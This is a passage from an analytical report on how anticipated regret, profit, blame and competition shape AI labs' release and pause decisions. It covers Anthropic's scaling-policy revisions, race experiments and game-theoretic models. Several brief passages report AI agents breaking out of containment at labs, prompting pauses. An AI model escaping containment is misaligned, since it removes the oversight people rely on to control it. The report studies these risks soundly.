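Labs have also made parts of their policies depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

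Anthropic already had a clause of this kind before it rewrote its policy. Under that clause, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the clause in full in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the policy and its critics.

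These clauses work by reducing L. If a rival's model has an even chance of doing the same damage anyway, our lab's release adds only half of the 90, and the threshold becomes 10 / (10 + 45), or 18.2 per cent. Managers who double-count their regret at being beaten reach the same figure. If the chance is 90 per cent, L falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 53 per cent. The arithmetic is sound when the estimate of that chance is right, but a lab that is eager to release can raise the threshold as far as it likes by assuming a higher chance.

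The trigger for such a clause therefore matters. OpenAI's wording requires a release, which anyone can verify. Anthropic's old wording also covered a rival that was "about to" pass a threshold, so a forecast or rumour could have been enough to trigger it. In November 2022, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours about a chatbot that Anthropic had no plans to launch. A clause that depends on what rivals are about to do makes that kind of fear a formal part of the decision.

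Under its current policy, Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to risks that other developers impose anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must compare its protections with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members, must all approve the decision. These requirements force managers to write down how reckless they think their rivals are, though they may still overestimate it.

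### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

When Anthropic first published its policy in September 2023, it promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted by Mowshowitz). In 2024 it restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. By May 2025 the wording was already looser in places. In that month's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately.

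On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved the most demanding safeguards to the second category and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors and concern models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

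| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and cannot show this | No promise to delay |

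The third row follows from the fact that Anthropic has made no promise for that case, where regret at being beaten would be strongest. The company has promised to wait when it cannot be beaten, or when its rivals are being careful too. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, and in April it clarified that it was always free to pause, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

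Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that stopping would not help anyone and that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic similarly argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

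Anthropic's other reasons were that its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and nobody could meet the highest security requirements alone. It considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

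Kaplan's argument, like Bessent's about China, is weaker if rivals would slow down in response to a pause. It also assumes that Anthropic's place at the frontier benefits everyone. That may be true, but any lab with a good opinion of itself could make the same claim. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". That counts partly in its favour, because the company changed the rule before facing pressure from a particular launch.

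Anthropic's critics cared as much about the broken promise as about the new policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account. He recalled its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The image comes from Ulysses, who had himself tied to a mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member now used the same image to explain why the company wanted flexibility instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

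Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once dismissed a critic who doubted that the scaling policy made clear when the company would pause. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had meant only that it was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. Ruben Bloom remembered employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, they pointed to the scaling policy, which now no longer held either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

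Defenders replied that conditions had changed. The researcher known as davidad argued that voluntary commitments had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement among labs, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like. He thought the new promises still had some force because they let outsiders verify more.

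Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the pledge later. But he pointed out that the old clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only after a rival had created the danger or was about to, while the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to create it, a difference Kaplan's explanation omits. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost.

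Anthropic has since interrupted some training for several weeks and delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though its policy did not require the delay. It is doubtful that this meets the test, because six weeks is short and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. But the old pledge forced no publicly known pause in two and a half years. The models had also become more dangerous by the summer of 2026, so the comparison does not prove that discretion works better than promises, but it is some evidence against the view that only a promise can make a lab stop.

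### Fixing thresholds in advance

The argument for setting a risk threshold early is that anticipated regret changes with time. Months before a launch, managers can calmly weigh regret over a harmful release against regret over being beaten by a rival, and settle on a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Three weeks before a rival's launch, regret at being beaten is vivid, and they may accept 18.2 per cent. A threshold set earlier protects them from this, provided that breaking it has consequences.

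The loss from breaking their word need not be large to stop managers from releasing a model. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent and the managers now give double weight to regret at being beaten. Releasing feels worth 3.5 more than holding (0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 90), although its real value is minus 5. They will hold if they expect to lose more than 3.5 in trust and staff by breaking their word.

But the same penalty works against the managers if the threshold was wrong. Suppose B really has risen to 20 because the model turns out to be far more useful than anyone expected. Releasing is then actually worth 3.5 more than holding, but the promise stops them from releasing. The penalty is the same whether the benefit has really risen or the managers are only swayed by regret. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, since managers swayed by regret will also say that circumstances have changed.

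Holden Karnofsky, who argued within Anthropic for the new policy, objects to binding commitments because he thinks labs know too little to choose them wisely, so they may choose badly and regret it later, as Anthropic did. Mowshowitz remarks that everybody who prefers not to make binding commitments says this. Karnofsky has a point, since Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chatbots and could hardly have specified the right safeguards for AI that does research. But Mowshowitz does too, because the objection applies to every promise about an uncertain future. Managers are also most likely to base a decision on a vivid fear when they are uncertain.

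A lab can also keep its promise but change the threshold it depends on. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. It changed the definition of its automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Since the July revision, the threshold does not apply if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic described the threshold as "difficult to operationalize", and each change may have been an honest improvement. But the company was changing the threshold just as its models approached it, a week before the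 date by which METR thought they could plausibly have crossed it.

Whether advance thresholds protect a lab therefore depends a good deal on how the lab may change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice. A rule that looser thresholds take effect only after 90 days would let a lab correct a mistake but prevent it from loosening its thresholds in the three weeks before a rival's launch. The rule would also delay urgent, justified corrections by up to 90 days, so it suits dangers that are large compared with the value of three months' sales. Stricter thresholds could still take effect immediately.

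Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a much more powerful model to help build the next. This would have a similar effect on that one decision. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. A law would also ease the pressure on managers to break their promises, because their rivals would have to wait too. Voluntary promises among labs don't have that advantage while nobody can see who is keeping them. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Anthropic warned in June, according to Quartz (2026), and a lab that secretly carried on while the others paused could take the lead.

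## Is it regret? Incentives, blame and calculation as other explanations

Release dates and public statements do not show why a lab released or paused a model, because several motives can lead to the same choice. Executives who explain a decision are also addressing investors, employees, regulators and perhaps a future court, and they may not know their own motives well. The motive affects which remedies would work. A 90-day wait before loosening a threshold helps managers whose fear of a rival will pass, but it does little to restrain managers who earn more by releasing early.

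No study appears to have measured anticipated regret among AI developers or executives. The closest is *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), which examined how developers think about responsibility. They typically treated it as a matter of money, customer relations or law rather than ethics. The possibility of physical harm gave them more personal reasons to act responsibly, but they ignored social and emotional effects and left the main responsibility to users. These findings predate ChatGPT by three years and concern responsibility, which is only one part of regret.

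### Profit, blame, publicity and calculation

Self-interest can explain a lab's decisions even if its leaders sincerely worry about AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In Karpf's view, Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and his plan for pacing AI development would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise the plan whenever it gets in the way.

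People in the industry give a gentler account, in which managers would like to slow down but competition prevents them. According to Axios, a lab that slows down alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". Managers may well release a model on the same day whether they want to win or fear losing.

Profit can also explain why a lab would accept a risk that is bad for everyone else. In Section 7, a gain of 10 and a loss of 90 gave a release threshold of 10 per cent. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If it would go bankrupt after paying 30, its own loss stops there and the victims bear the rest, so its threshold rises to 10 / (10 + 30), or 25 per cent. Insurance may not cover the victims' losses either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned investors that the entire insurance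 industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Some of Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation poorly. In early 2026 the company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A reputation for principle may be worth money later, but the refusal put government business at risk immediately. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). That status lets managers give up some profit, though it does little to require it.

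Managers may instead fear what other people will do to them if a decision goes wrong. Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for this, with a risk section of 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Shareholders will find it harder to sue a company for hiding a danger that it described at such length. Fear of blame can also favour a release, because a manager who holds back a model while every rival releases has to explain the lost sales alone.

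Marcus favoured publicity as the explanation for Mythos. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is. The State of AI, a trade site, argues that talk of existential risk has set Anthropic apart from its competitors for five years at little cost, and mentions a recruit who joined because of the company's reputation for safety. It adds that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors there. Publicity explains labs' warnings better than their decisions to hold models back, since a lab that wanted only attention could issue the warning and still release on schedule.

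Finally, managers may have sincerely estimated the gains and harms and chosen the option with the highest expected value. This would explain OpenAI's extra tests of its open-weight model in 2025 (Section 6). It could also explain why Amodei builds AI even though, as Nolan reports, he puts the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If he believed, for example, that the chance was 20 per cent with Anthropic in the race and 21 per cent without it, continuing would be the better choice by his own estimates. This explanation is hard to test because almost any decision is consistent with some set of probabilities and payoffs, and labs have not published the ones behind their releases.

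### Telling the explanations apart

The five motives differ in what should change a decision when everything else stays the same.

| Managers' main motive | What should affect the decision | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding regret | Whether they will learn how the other option would have turned out | Whether anyone else learns it |
| Avoiding blame and liability | Who is watching and who can sue | What only they will ever know |
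| Gaining publicity | Whether they can announce the decision | Benefits that nobody will hear about |
| Private profit | The company's own revenue, costs and damages | Harm for which it will never pay |
| Expected value for everyone | The size and probability of all gains and harms | Where the evidence came from |

The cleanest test for regret is to change what managers will learn about the option they reject. Suppose a rival will soon launch a similar model, but only in countries where the lab does no business. The launch will take none of the lab's customers, but it will show the managers what they gave up by waiting. If they want to avoid regret, they should become keener to release. If they care only about profit or expected value, they have no new reason to hurry. They may even prefer to wait, because they can learn about the risks from the rival's launch without releasing their own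 model.

A second test compares a lab's response to its own incidents with its response to equally informative news from elsewhere. Suppose two labs use the same software to contain their AI agents, and agents break out at one of them. Both labs learn about the same flaw, so managers who calculate the risks should react equally at both. But people regret their own decisions, so managers who fear regret should react more strongly at the lab where the breakout happened.

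In practice the evidence is seldom equal, because a lab learns more about its own staff and systems from its own breach than from another lab's. People also tend to trust their own experience for reasons unrelated to regret. *Patients' and physicians' perceptions and attitudes about oral anticoagulation and atrial fibrillation*, a review of research on blood-thinning drugs, describes a study in which physicians said they often gave their professional experience more weight than research findings. So if a lab reacts more strongly to its own incident, that is only weak evidence of regret.

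Near misses can help test for regret if they teach the same lesson and differ only in how close they came to disaster. Testers might find a serious flaw the night before a launch or a month before it. They learn the same thing about the model in both cases, but managers can picture the disaster more easily when the flaw is found the night before, so they should become more cautious if they fear regret. Likewise, losing a race by two days may hurt more than losing by two months, even if the company loses the same number of customers.

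To test whether managers are trying to avoid blame, researchers could ask them to make one decision in confidence and a similar one that the press or a court would later examine. If the managers decide the same way in both cases, fear of other people's judgement probably does not explain their choices.

Nobody has run these tests at an AI lab, but they can be applied roughly to three decisions from earlier sections. Anthropic made no announcement when it held back the first Claude in 2022, which is evidence against publicity as a motive and makes fear of blame unlikely. Profit also explains the decision poorly, although the managers could not have known how much a chatbot would earn. Fear of causing harm and a sincere calculation could each explain it. Anthropic's release of Claude after ChatGPT does not show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT's launch revealed the success Anthropic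 had missed and also removed much of the reason to wait.

Google kept LaMDA private until ChatGPT showed what a release could bring, then hurried to release its own chatbot. Anticipated regret could explain this reversal if managers regret only the outcomes they can see. Profit and calculation could also explain it, because ChatGPT was a commercial threat and provided new evidence about users (Section 4). Dean's remark about "reputational risk" suggests that fear of blame, or at least of its commercial consequences, contributed to the delay.

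OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 followed a breach by its own agents, and Altman's use of the word "viscerally" suggests he felt this incident more than others. Anthropic had also had incidents of its own when it halted some training. But the breach at OpenAI revealed weaknesses in the company's security and put it under public scrutiny, so calculation or blame could also have led it to pause. To tell whether regret caused the pause, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done if the same agents had escaped from another lab with the same defences.

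### People and language models in simulated races

Experimenters can control conditions that outsiders studying AI labs cannot. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company. They analysed the choices of 338 players. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

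A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The last two columns below apply these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both always choose Safe | Average points each if both always choose Unsafe |
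|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

If the players had calculated closely, the maximum risk should have made a large difference to their choices. But Unsafe choices fell by only about 8 percentage points from the lowest risk to the two higher ones, and the planned comparison between 60 and 90 per cent found no significant difference. Even the 8-point drop is uncertain, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the low-risk group later, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Players' choices among gambles before the race also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

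The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind chose Unsafe more often in the next round, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

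The experiment measured how much risk players took, but players never rated the regret they expected. A closing survey only let them explain their reasoning in their own words, and the researchers did not vary what players would learn about the option they had rejected. Players who copied an opponent's Unsafe choice may also have been making a sensible calculation, since a player who fell behind got no prize. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment could not show whether players feared harming others. In a better test of regret, researchers would tell only half the players in advance that, if they lost, they would learn whether the winner had escaped a setback.

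Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race. They collected 60 sets of choices from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 human players.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

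GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the averages hide large differences between how humans and models played. When the researchers sorted the sequences of choices into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the humans but only two in Claude Opus 5's sequences. The opponent's last move best predicted what a human would do next, while the distance between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move.

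The models' choices also depended on how the researchers described the company's executive. In races with three to five players and no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the prompt gave the executive a strong appetite for risk, the order reversed, with the model choosing Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. A model may also choose without correctly working out the payoffs. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not measure regret, and their results give reason for caution about using language models as stand-ins for the people who run labs.

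### Managers outside AI

*How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, provides the best evidence on managers. In its first experiment, 126 managers who make decisions about new products imagined running innovation at a company that makes car sensors. Half read that they had earlier backed a brake sensor that failed. The others read that they had advised against launching the brake sensor and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. All then decided whether to spend another €3 million on launching an airbag sensor that was forecast to miss every target for profit, sales and market share.

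Managers who had missed the earlier success rated their willingness to fund the airbag sensor 1.2 points higher on an 11-point scale. They could learn little about the airbag sensor from the brake sensor, so a careful calculation should hardly have changed. The result resembles the judgements about football coaches in Section 5, where people expected more regret from repeating a choice that had just failed. But the effect was fairly small, and this experiment did not measure regret.

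In the second experiment, 176 other managers first made a decision about self-repairing concrete and learned that it had turned out badly, whichever option they had chosen. They then returned to a struggling adhesive project. The project's forecast value was $1.17 million, but the company could sell the technology immediately for $1.8 million. Although selling was worth $630,000 more, 64 per cent of the managers recommended continuing.

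The managers also rated five statements about the regret they might feel. One described delaying the project and seeing a competitor release a similar product first, which is almost exactly regret at being beaten. It received the highest average rating, 4.9, while the two statements about regretting further spending averaged 4.4 and 4.6. Each extra point of expected regret over stopping went with a 0.78-point increase in willingness to continue, and each extra point of expected regret over continuing went with a 0.48-point decrease. The difference in size between these two figures could be due to chance.

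These figures do not prove that regret caused the choices. The managers rated their expected regret after seeing the bad forecast, around the time they decided, so some may have expected little regret because they had already made up their minds. The earlier failure did not clearly change how much regret they expected, except among managers with certain personality traits. The statements they rated did not separate regret from fear of blame. The statements also concerned wasted money rather than injured customers, so they provide little evidence about regret at causing harm.

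Experiments can separate regret from related motives to some extent. *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment* (Wong and Kwong, 2007) reports four studies in which people persisted more with a failing course of action when they had more reason to expect regret over withdrawing. This effect was in addition to that of being personally responsible for the original decision. This is some evidence that people who persist are not only defending their past choices, although responsibility is not the same as blame.

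The closest evidence on harm to users concerns guilt. In *Using Perspective-Taking to De-escalate Launch Date Commitment*, Lee, Lee and Keil (2018) gave laboratory participants a software product with severe known defects and a planned launch date. Participants who took the users' viewpoint became less committed to the date than those who took the shareholders'. Anticipated guilt helped explain the difference. An AI lab's decision may therefore depend partly on whether anyone in the discussion describes how a failure would harm the model's users.

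Fear of blame has the most direct evidence from real decisions. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager rejects the option they think best for the organisation to protect themselves. On average, the managers said 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one, and 17 per cent said at least half were partly defensive.

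Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams looked for the causes of a failure instead of a culprit. The survey cannot show which came first, and the managers were civil servants, who face different pressures from executives in a commercial race. Few of them saw legal consequences as an important reason for defensive decisions, whereas doctors often order unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit. The managers' examples more often involved avoiding conflict (35 per cent) or giving in to superiors (19 per cent). At a lab, a safety manager who doubts a launch but approves it to avoid a quarrel with the chief executive would be making a defensive decision.

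Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors who, before the 2008 financial crisis, bought assets because everyone else was buying, even though they thought the assets were overpriced. A lab manager who releases a doubtful model after all the lab's rivals have released theirs is similarly protected from blame, since critics would have to blame the whole industry.

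## Do choices weighted by regret agree with expected value?

The option with the least expected regret is also the option with the most expected value (proved in Section 2). This holds for whatever payoffs the managers put in the table, so the quality of their choice depends on whose payoffs those are. For example, a manager who releases a doubtful model because every rival has released one may be doing the best thing for the company while harming everyone else.

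Economists who study AI races use three standards. Under the private standard, managers count only their own lab's gains and losses. The joint standard counts those of all the labs. The social standard also counts those of customers and everyone else a model could help or harm.

Suppose launching a model early would bring a lab sales worth 10, including 8 taken from its only rival. The expected loss from an accident is 2 for each lab and 20 for the public, while customers gain 5 from getting the model sooner.

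| Standard | Calculation | Value of launching early |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| Joint | 10 − 8 − 2 − 2 | −2 |
| Social | 10 − 8 − 2 − 2 + 5 − 20 | −17 |

Managers who felt every regret in exact proportion would still launch if they regretted only what happened to their own company. The best choice for the labs together can also differ from the best choice for society. If customers gained 30 instead of 5, the early launch would be worth 8 to society, but the labs together would still prefer to wait.

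### Releasing too early or too late

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a lab without rivals would choose what society wants. A safe model earns the lab 1 and gives its customers a benefit of C. An unsafe model does damage of D, of which the lab pays L. In the simplest version, the lab releases the model if the probability that it is unsafe is below 1 / (1 + L), while society would want it released if that probability is below (1 + C) / (1 + C + D). The two thresholds are equal when L = D / (1 + C).

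For example, if customers gain 3 and the damage is 40, the lab should pay 10, which puts both thresholds at 9.1 per cent. If it pays only 4, its threshold rises to 20 per cent and it releases too readily. If it pays the full 40, its threshold falls to 2.4 per cent and it holds back models that society would want, because it bears all of the harm for only a quarter of the benefit.

Competition adds further errors. In the version with two labs, each can release immediately or test its model privately and release later. A lab that releases first keeps more than half of the market. Suppose that tests catch every unsafe model, that each model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe model costs its lab 10. An immediate release then loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.9 − 1.0), so the labs would earn most together by waiting. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two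 models' safety, and equal weight on both periods, the formulas give these outcomes:

| Market share the first lab keeps | Gain from going first | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Both wait, or both release |
| 70% | 0.17 | Both release |

At 60 per cent, each lab's choice depends on what it expects from the other. A lab that releases alone bears the whole average loss of 0.1, but two labs that release together split it, so a lab loses less by releasing if its rival does too. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. It resembles the regret game of Section 3, but neither lab here feels regret. A lab that hurries only when its rival does may be maximising its own profit.

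Labs can also wait too long. If two labs' models share the same flaws, each lab can learn from the other's launch whether its own model is safe. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 14 per cent, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe models, and the first lab to release keeps 60 per cent of the market. The labs would earn more together if they released immediately, because real use would expose a flaw and they could then withdraw. But each would rather wait for the other to release first, so neither releases.

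That delay is a mistake only by the joint standard. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is very large, society generally does best if neither lab releases in the first period. They assume that a lab can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe model, which isn't possible once the weights are published.

### A race with a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between the private and the joint standard. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Using more shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research to build up protection.

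A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level.

Gan then calculates how large a reduction in danger a lab would need to accept one more month of delay. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe.

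1. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down equally, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. The month only postpones their income, which costs 0.25 per cent of its value. The labs should accept the month if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent.
2. A lab that slows down alone loses the same 0.25 per cent and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the prize. Its total loss is 2.75 per cent.
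3. The lab's caution removes danger only from its own work, which is a third of the total. A month that would lower the hazard by 3 per cent if every lab took it lowers it by only 1 per cent if one lab does.
4. To make up for a loss of 2.75 per cent, the month must therefore be worth three times as much on the all-lab scale, or about 8.3 per cent.

The lab requires 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay as the common rule does. The labs together should accept any one-month delay that improves safety by between 0.25 and 8.3 per cent, but none of them will accept it alone.

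| | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All follow a common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75 per cent is an input to the scenario. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan also chose how strongly the prize attracts labs so that they would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for labs to race this fast, but it can't show that they are doing so.

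The case for slowing down also depends on how much safety research achieves in a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls this the one number that nobody knows. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

Two forces separate the racing labs from the common rule. One is the prize, and the other is that each lab ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates. The share of the gap that the prize explains depends on which force Gan removes first:

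| | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gan removes the prize first | 91% | 69% |
| Gan removes the prize second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 75 per cent scenario, removing the prize lowers the probability of catastrophe to 12 per cent, most of the way to 6 per cent. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own work, the probability falls to 33 per cent, so removing the prize afterwards accounts for less of the reduction. The prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. At the lower risk, the prize explains less than half of the gap on average, so competition for first place is not always the main problem.

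When one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their capability spending only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when every lab follows the rule. This supports Anthropic's view that one lab cannot do much alone, but not Kaplan's stronger statement that stopping would not help anyone. If the prize were smaller, though, rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

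Gan's model does not include regret, but its variants suggest what effect regret would have. If the prize depended twice as strongly on speed, the labs would spend as much as they could on capability, and the risk would rise to 81 per cent. If it depended half as strongly on speed, the risk would fall to 49 per cent. If managers at all three labs gave double weight to regret at being beaten, they would behave much like the labs in the first variant. This would raise the risk by only 6 percentage points, because the labs were already spending close to the maximum on capability. Halving their concern for the prize would lower the risk by 26 points.

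The common rule is best for the labs as a group but may not be best for society. Gan's calculation leaves out the benefits to customers, which could justify a faster pace, and the losses to people with no stake in a lab, which could justify a slower one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to four layers of control:

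- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

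The accord does not limit how fast the labs develop AI. In Gan's model, every lab therefore still gains as much from speeding up, and the race continues as before. The audits could reduce the danger by leading labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond to the added safety by spending more on capability. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the probability would be 4 per cent.

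A fall of 21 points is a large benefit for an agreement that does nothing about speed. Gan also does not model what auditors might find, such as a flaw serious enough to stop a launch. Labs in the model know how fast their rivals are moving, whereas OpenAI hurried in 2022 because of a rumour. Audits could calm such fears about rivals if rivals saw each other's results, but the accord does not require the companies to publish them.

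Rules about timing can fail too. Qi considers a rule that makes a lab wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it. If the lab has to freeze the model during a three-month wait, a lab that would have launched in month 12 would declare its model finished in month 9 and still launch in month 12, but with a worse model. Qi finds that a minimum standard of quality works better, because a lab cannot meet it by declaring early. A waiting period doesn't cause this problem if the lab can keep fixing the model during the wait.

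### Giving defenders a head start

The models discussed so far assume that everyone gets a new AI model at the same time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a lab choose how many weeks defenders get it before attackers do. Both sides look for the same software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write and test a fix, send it out and wait for users to install it. With equal tools, the attacker therefore tends to finish first.

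This is why giving both attackers and defenders a better model may not help. When Landolt and colleagues upgraded both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34 on their scale) and the defenders' losses hardly changed. When only the defenders had Mythos and the attackers had the model before it, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defenders' losses fell by more than a quarter.

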